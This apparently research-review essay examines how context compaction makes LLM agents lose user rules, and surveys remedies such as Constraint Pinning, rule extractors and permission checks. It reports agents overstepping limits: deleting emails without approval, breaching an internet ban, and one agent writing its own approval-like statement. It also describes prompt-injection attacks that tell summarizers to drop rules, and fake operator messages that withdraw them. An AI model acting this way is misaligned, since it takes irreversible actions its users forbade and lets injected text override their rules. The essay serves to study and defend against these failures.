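| Stop after five failed attempts | The number of failures so far | It can fail five more times |
| Don't spend more than $100 | The amount spent so far | It can spend another $100 |
| Stop at 6 pm | The time | No harm, if it can check a clock |

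Losing a record of approval makes the agent more cautious, so it asks an unnecessary question, while losing a count of earlier failures makes it less cautious, because it starts again from zero. The agent can sometimes recover the missing information, for example by checking an account balance or a deployment log, but only if it realizes that something is missing.

Even a careful summary can contain a wrong count because of how the harness builds the new context. In SUPO, the harness removes the latest tool call before the summary is written, so if that call was a failed attempt, the summary can't include it. If this happened at two compactions, an agent told to stop after five failures would stop after seven.

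CompactionRL has the opposite risk, because the last two turns stay in the context next to the summary. If the summary lists three failures and two of them happened in those turns, the agent may count those two again and stop too early. Li and colleagues ask the model to summarize only the earlier part of the conversation, which should prevent this if the model complies.

Outcome rewards can teach an agent to keep a number that the task needs, as in SUPO's puzzle about students' heights, where the count was part of the answer. This may not extend to the number of failed deployments, which isn't part of a working website.

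CompactionRL's summaries scored only slightly higher for recording earlier failures, and even a high score wouldn't guarantee a correct count. After four failed deployments, a summary could include the useful fact that "deployment fails because the port is in use" but omit the number of failures. Summaries can also preserve a failure that no longer matters. Li and colleagues describe a case in which a model trained without compaction reported an old database failure as the current state of the tests, although a later test run had succeeded. Under a rule to stop after five failures in a row, such an error could keep the count going after a success should have reset it.

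The reward may even favour summaries that omit the count of failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others (an invented rate). An agent that stops after five failures succeeds in 67% of runs, and one that stops after 13 succeeds in 95%. Summaries without the count would then be followed by success more often, so training would make them more common.

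Unlike in the general argument about dropped constraints, the summary here still states the rule and the agent follows it, but forgetting is still rewarded. The effect is smaller than the numbers suggest, because repeated attempts usually aren't independent. Someone who says "stop after five" often suspects that a sixth attempt would fail for the same reason as the first five.

### When summaries fail: the T1 study

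In September 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that agents had lost track of their own work on a large scale during one training campaign. The requested summaries were too long for the available context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness kept a short fragment of the history instead.

The agents repeated work they had already finished. The average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs reached their time limits. Training continued without crashing, and the harness kept collecting and scoring runs, so the problem could easily have been mistaken for agents becoming slower or more thorough.

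Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents lost users' constraints. But a fragment of recent history is unlikely to contain instructions given at the start, as Wang and colleagues found when they kept only the last five turns. Repeating finished work is also worse for some tasks than for others. Compiling a program twice wastes a few minutes, but an agent that forgets it has paid an invoice may pay it again.

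The number of turns can rise because the agents are doing more useful work, repeating actions that earn reward, or forgetting what they have done. T1's main training run is an example of the first. Its average rose from about 10 turns to 21 and then levelled off, while the score on a separate benchmark rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. Yang and colleagues attribute the rise in the campaign with the failed summaries to forgetting, but they don't report a rerun with only the summaries repaired, which would have settled whether that was the cause.

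They warn against responding to such growth with a length penalty before checking what the agents remember. A penalty lowers the reward for long runs, but it can't restore the missing history. An agent that doesn't know it has finished a step won't know to skip it, so it can only save time by doing less of the work it believes remains.

Suppose the trainer subtracted 0.01 for each turn. Passing another check is worth 0.05 in T1, so a check that takes six turns would no longer be worth attempting. The same penalty would discourage an agent from running the tests before it commits or asking the user a question, since each takes a turn. Length penalties wouldn't fix the memory problem, and they could make agents worse at following process rules and approval requirements.

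The team had a different problem with such a penalty. When they subtracted a term for length in an earlier experiment, the number of turns grew past 50 without levelling off. They left length penalties out of the main run.

### Approval requirements in training without a user

The incentive is clearest for instructions such as "show me the changes before you commit them". Most of the training tasks described so far have no user who could reply, so when an agent asks for approval, its reward depends on how the harness handles the missing reply.

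If the harness treats the agent's question as a final answer, the run ends with the work unfinished and probably scores 0. If the harness lets the agent wait, the run eventually reaches a limit. Some harnesses might send an automatic message to continue. An agent could learn from that message that asking is a formality, or that any reply counts as a yes.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a bug fix. Three fix the bug and score 1, three fail and score 0, and two stop to ask for approval, as the user instructed, and also score 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each successful attempt +1.29. The two that stopped for approval get −0.77, the same as the failed fixes.

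SUPO's exclusion would weaken this effect if the waiting runs ended at the step limit. Those runs would no longer count directly against waiting, but the successful runs would still make acting without approval more probable. Scoring partial work would also weaken the effect. Under T1's reward, an agent that had passed six of eight checks and then stopped to ask would get 0.30 instead of a possible 0.40. It would lose a quarter of the reward rather than all of it, but waiting would still add no reward.

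The same gap affects summaries. In the earlier worked example, training pushed the summary towards omitting a costly rule with a strength of −0.019. If waiting always scores 0, and an agent whose summary has lost the rule goes ahead and succeeds half the time, the push is

0.25 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.125

which is more than six times as strong. As with other costly rules, though, the agent could also learn to ignore the requirement while its context still states it.

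All of this is inferred from the reward rules, not from measurements of how training on approval requirements affects agents. It applies only when training tasks contain such requirements, and bug fixes and search questions rarely do. For an agent trained on those tasks, the more likely problem is lack of practice, because it has had thousands of chances to learn to finish a task alone but few or none to learn that pausing can be the right way to end a turn.

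At least one reinforcement learning method, MUA-RL, which Lu and colleagues cite, trains agents that interact with users while working with tools. But including a user isn't enough to teach an agent to wait for a reply. The user would have to refuse some requests, or the agent could learn to assume a yes. The score would also have to penalize acting before the reply. Otherwise, an agent that asks and immediately goes ahead, as one did in Wang and colleagues' inbox test, would score just as well and finish sooner.

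Li and Shi's experiments give some reason to think that agents can learn to respect approval requirements, which are much like the preconditions that their agents learned to check. To train an agent to do this across compactions, the harness would have to compact the context after the user gives the instruction and before it applies. The agent would then have to work out from the remaining context whether and how the user had answered the request for approval.

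## Ways to make constraints survive compaction

Most developers can't retrain the models they use, but they can change the harness so that the user's rules don't depend on a summary.

### Keeping rules away from the summarizer

A harness can re-send the user's first message, word for word, after every compaction, as SUPO and RECAP do during training. This usually adds little overhead, but a rule the user adds later is still kept only if the summary includes it.

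Another option is to keep the oldest and newest turns and compress those in between. Chen compared this with three other methods. Agents broke their rule in 0% of episodes with this method, compared with 38% when the harness dropped the oldest turns, 36% with hierarchical summaries, and 26% with a single summary. The test favors this method because the rule always appears near the start of the session. The method would not protect a rule given in the middle.

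The system message usually protects a rule too, but the harness would have to copy in anything that the user typed into the chat.

### Constraint Pinning

Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, can protect a rule from any part of the session. The harness copies the rule into a separate buffer that is never compacted and reinserts the exact text after each summary. It also checks that the new context still implies the rule. The pinned text takes about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

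Pinning brought violations back to 0% for all seven models in Chen's main test. In a larger run with five models, the rate was again 0%, with a 95% interval that reached 1.4%.

Pinning also worked when an adversary tried to get the rule deleted. In these tests, the adversary controlled only text that the agent read, such as a web page or a tool's output. In one test, the adversary added a large amount of text to crowd out the rule. In the other, it inserted an instruction for the summarizer to omit the "deprecated compliance preamble". Without pinning, agents broke the rule in 26% and 28% of episodes, no more often than after ordinary compaction.

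Better wording made the attack much more effective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke a rule under the original instruction, but it did so in 65% of episodes when the inserted text told the summarizer to drop policy notes to stay within its token budget. Even that instruction shouldn't remove a pinned rule, because the summarizer doesn't control the buffer.

Marking outside text as untrusted, a common defence against inserted instructions, didn't help. The violation rate was 43% under ordinary compaction and 45% under attack, compared with 40% and 42% with no defence. A warning about untrusted text can't restore a rule that is missing from the summary.

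A defence could also reach 0% by making agents refuse everything. Chen therefore gave three models seven permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the spending limit. Agents completed 99% of them with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in the full history, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

Chen then looked for conditions in which pinning fails, using three models and the five company rules, with 60 episodes per condition.

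| Condition | Violations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary compaction, rule not pinned | 50% |
| Rule pinned | 0% |
| Rule pinned among 15 unrelated rules | 0% |
| Rule pinned, and a tool output that the harness later summarizes declares it withdrawn | 2% |
| Rule pinned, and a recent message posing as the operator withdraws it | 17% |
| As above, with a note that conversation and tool content can't override pinned rules | 10% |

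The fake operator message works because it and the pinned rule both appear as text in the same context, and the model can't reliably identify who wrote either. Chen says the added note halves the remaining violations, but the difference is about four episodes and could be due to chance.

### Finding rules as users state them

Pinning can protect a rule only after the harness has identified it. Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with no extra training to look for new rules after each user message and store them in a list outside the conversation.

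Suppose an agent has drafted an email and asks, "Should I show you drafts before I send them?" The user replies, "Yes, do that going forward. And make this one shorter."

1. The harness gives the small model the user's reply, the agent's previous message, and the current list of rules.
2. The model uses the agent's message to work out that "that" means showing drafts.
3. It considers whether each instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. Showing drafts would, but shortening this email wouldn't. The prompt tells the model to leave out doubtful cases.
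4. If the rule isn't already on the list, the harness adds a one-sentence version, such as "Show the user each email draft before sending it". The model also returns the user's words that support it.
5. At the next compaction, the harness places the list after the summary.

The list contained the planted rule in 90.3% of chats, 93.7% of tool-use histories and 95.1% of research histories. Adding the list to the compacted context raised compliance to 93.4%, 96.2% and 96.3%, respectively, within about two percentage points of the rate when the researchers restated the rule themselves. The chats averaged 257 user messages, and processing one took at most 13 seconds in total.

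Retention was lowest for action constraints, at 88.2% on average and 82.7% in chats. These include instructions to wait for approval, and an agent that loses those instructions can do the most harm.

The test also made rules easy to find because every planted rule began with "For the rest of this session", which is what the third step looks for. Summer Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" has no such phrase and could easily look like part of a single task, so the small model might have left it out. Wang and colleagues report the extractor's results for planted rules but not for the 126 constraints from GitHub issues. They also don't report how often it misclassified one-off requests as standing rules, an error that could restrict the agent for the rest of the session.

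The extractor looks for rules only in user messages, so it misses any in a policy document that a tool returned.

### Better prompts and repeated instructions

Changing the summarization prompt takes less compute than running a second model. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt, telling the summarizer to preserve and explicitly state every user constraint that should govern later responses. They tested it on chats, the hardest of their three kinds of history.

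| Method | Rules retained | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 1.3% | 54.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with the added sentence | 24.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 3.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, with the added sentence | 37.6% | 71.2% |
| Extractor's list added after the summary | 90.3% | 93.4% |

The sentence helps a lot, but the summary still omits most rules. The extractor probably does better because it checks one message at a time, while the summarizer has to find the rule among 100,000 tokens and write up everything else as well. Prompting a stronger model doesn't reliably solve this either, since GPT-5.3-Codex usually dropped every rule even though Salle and colleagues' prompt asked for constraints.

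Users can also stress or repeat a rule, but neither reliably preserves it. Even when rules were introduced as important constraints, gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt lost nearly four out of five of them in tool-use histories. Restating a rule just before compaction should be more efficient than repeating it throughout, but users often don't know when compaction is coming, so a harness could warn them.

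Compacting earlier is less promising than it looks. Retention in tool-use histories was about 90% at 10,000 tokens, but a session of 100,000 tokens would then need about ten compactions. If each had an independent 90% chance of keeping the rule, the chance of keeping it through all ten would be

0.9^10 = 35%

That is almost the same as the 36% that gpt-oss-120b retained with the Pi prompt in a single compaction of 100,000 tokens. The real figure for repeated compactions is probably higher, because rules that survive one compaction are more likely to survive the next. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so the best threshold for a whole session is still unknown.

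### Changing or retraining the summarizer

A developer can have a different model write the summaries, but this may hurt the agent's work. Salle and colleagues tested this on PaperBench, in which agents reproduce research papers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's hardly changed. Developers therefore need to test a summarizer with the agent that will use it, measuring both retention of instructions and constraints and task success.

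Training could produce a summarizer that keeps more. In CompactionRL, Li and colleagues avoided a separate reward for summaries because hand-made measures might miss what the agent needs. Two later methods use measures that don't require a list of important details in advance.

The first comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, who trained a 2-billion-parameter summarizer that works with other models' agents. The trainer divides the old history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible text. A judge model then scores how much of each hidden block the reconstruction recovered (recall) and how much of the reconstruction was correct (precision). The reward is

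R = average over hidden blocks of (recall + precision) − 0.1 × summary length / maximum length

This reward doesn't depend on whether the agent finishes its task, so it removes the incentive to omit rules that make success harder. But it gives rules no special value. A 15-token rule is 3% of a 512-token block, so recovering it adds little to the score, and the length penalty encourages the summarizer to leave out small details.

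Zhang and colleagues also trained a version using a judge's overall score for the summary as the reward, which is close to what Li and colleagues wanted to avoid. The questions in LongMemEval-S are about long conversations, and its update questions are about information that has changed.

| Training of the 2B summarizer | Web search | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S, all questions | LongMemEval-S, updates |
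|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Judge's overall score | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

These results give some support to the concern about hand-made scores, since training on the judge's score produced worse results than training on reconstruction on both agent tasks. It still did better than no training on those tasks, and it gave by far the best result on changed information, which matters when users revise their rules. None of the three versions was trained on task success, so the comparison doesn't show whether CompactionRL would have done better with a separate summary score.

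RECAP, the second method, from Jiang and colleagues, rewards a summary when the agent goes on to act much as it would have with the full history. The reward can therefore register a lost rule, but only if the rule affects what the agent does next. Suppose the full history contains a ban on deleting files, and the model given that history would call the delete tool with a probability of 1%. After a summary that has lost the ban, the probability is 50%. Treating this as a choice between two options, RECAP's measure of the difference at that point is

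0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.6

If the agent wrote another 5,000 tokens before the next compaction, with an average difference of 0.01 per token, those tokens would add 50 to the total. The lost ban would then account for only 3% of it. If none of that work involved deleting files, losing the ban would add almost nothing to the total.

RECAP also preserves bad behaviour. If the agent ignores a rule that is still in its full history, as Shen's trained agents did with their call limit, a summary can omit the rule without changing how the agent acts. At a second compaction, the "full" history probably already includes the first summary, so a rule lost the first time would be missing from both that history and the new summary it is compared with.

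A more direct approach is to put known rules in the training tasks and check each summary for them. The trainer wrote the rules, so it doesn't have to guess which details matter, and the argument against hand-made scores has much less force. In the earlier worked example, summaries that dropped a costly rule had an expected reward of 0.576, against 0.5 for those that kept it. A bonus for stating the rule would favour keeping it once the bonus exceeded 0.076. With a bonus of 0.2, the push would be

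0.25 × (0.7 − 0.576) = +0.031

The agent could earn this bonus by copying the rule into its summary and then ignoring it, so violations would need a penalty too. Li and Shi's experiments suggest that such penalties can work, although their agents didn't have to carry rules through compaction. As in the experiment proposed earlier, the harness would also have to remove the user's original message. Training on varied rules would also matter, since an agent trained on only a few familiar prohibitions might learn to preserve little else.

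### Checking actions with a program

A program between the agent and its tools can enforce a rule regardless of what the summary contains. For example, when the agent calls the delete tool, the program checks for a recorded approval. If there is none, it blocks the call and asks the user.

Wang and colleagues' inbox had no such check, so every delete call ran immediately. The scripted user never approved a deletion, so a permission check would have stopped the deletions in all 30 sessions after ordinary compaction and in the 13 where the agent disobeyed a restated rule. Cutting off network access would have prevented the 26 breaches of the internet ban that Salle and colleagues counted after compaction.

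Chen argues that compaction also undermines this kind of enforcement, which assumes that the rule is present when the agent acts. That is a problem for a monitor that takes its rules from the agent's context, but not for a program that has its own copy of the rules.

The drawback is that permission checks can enforce only some constraints. Most of Chen's nine rules would be easy to enforce because Chen chose rules that a program could score. The program looks for signs of a violation, such as an outside email address or a purchase over $100, and the same code could run before the action instead of after it. But only about a third of ConPact's 15 rules restrict tool calls in a way that a permission check could enforce, such as not opening a confidential folder. A program could check some of the others in the finished reply, such as using only bullet points. Checking whether a source is primary,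 or whether the agent has restated a question in its own words, would be hard to automate.

A check must also cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. Blocking the delete tool achieves little if the agent can delete the same file with a shell command. And some rules give the agent more freedom, so a user who says "run commands without asking" would find a permission prompt before every command as annoying as an agent that had forgotten the instruction.

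Someone or something still has to turn the user's sentence into a check. The harness could offer common checks as settings, or a model could propose one for the user to confirm. Approval should come through a button or another channel that the agent can't write to. A check that searched the conversation for permission might have accepted the approval-like statement that one inbox agent wrote for itself. Chen also concludes that fake operator messages will remain a problem until operators have a trusted channel outside the model's text.

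The harness can also record details that summaries tend to lose. For example, if a user approves ten emails for deletion, the harness can store that list and block the deletion of any others. It can count failed deployments and end the run after the fifth, however many times the agent has compacted its context.

### Rules that change or pile up

All of these remedies work best for explicit rules. A user who rejects three drafts as too formal has shown a clear preference without stating it, so there is no sentence to pin. Chen excludes implicit constraints. A summary could record the preference, but this again relies on the summarizer to preserve it.

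Explicit rules can also go out of date, for example when a user who banned deletions later lets the agent delete spam. Wang and colleagues describe how their extractor adds rules and avoids duplicates, but not how it removes old rules. If it adds the permission as a second entry, the list will contain two conflicting instructions, and the agent will have to work out that the later one applies. If it treats the permission as part of the current task and leaves it out, the agent will keep asking for confirmation.

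Letting a model edit the list would solve this, but the model might delete a rule that still applies, as Memory-R1's untrained manager did with facts. A safer design would keep old entries, mark them as replaced, and show the user every change. The user could then correct a mistake before the agent acted on it.

A long list of pinned rules takes up little space, but a model may have trouble following it. At 47 tokens each, 100 rules would take up 4,700 tokens of a 200,000-token window. However, Chen tested pinning with at most 16 rules, and 100 may be much harder for a model to follow, especially if many concern tasks that ended hours ago.

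An agent may disobey even a short, current list of rules, as the 13 inbox sessions with a restated rule showed. The harness inserts pinned text after each compaction, but the text gets further from the end of the context as the agent works. The harness could instead move the rules to the end before every model call. That should make the agent less likely to neglect them but may not stop it from overriding them, so rules against irreversible actions also need a check outside the model.
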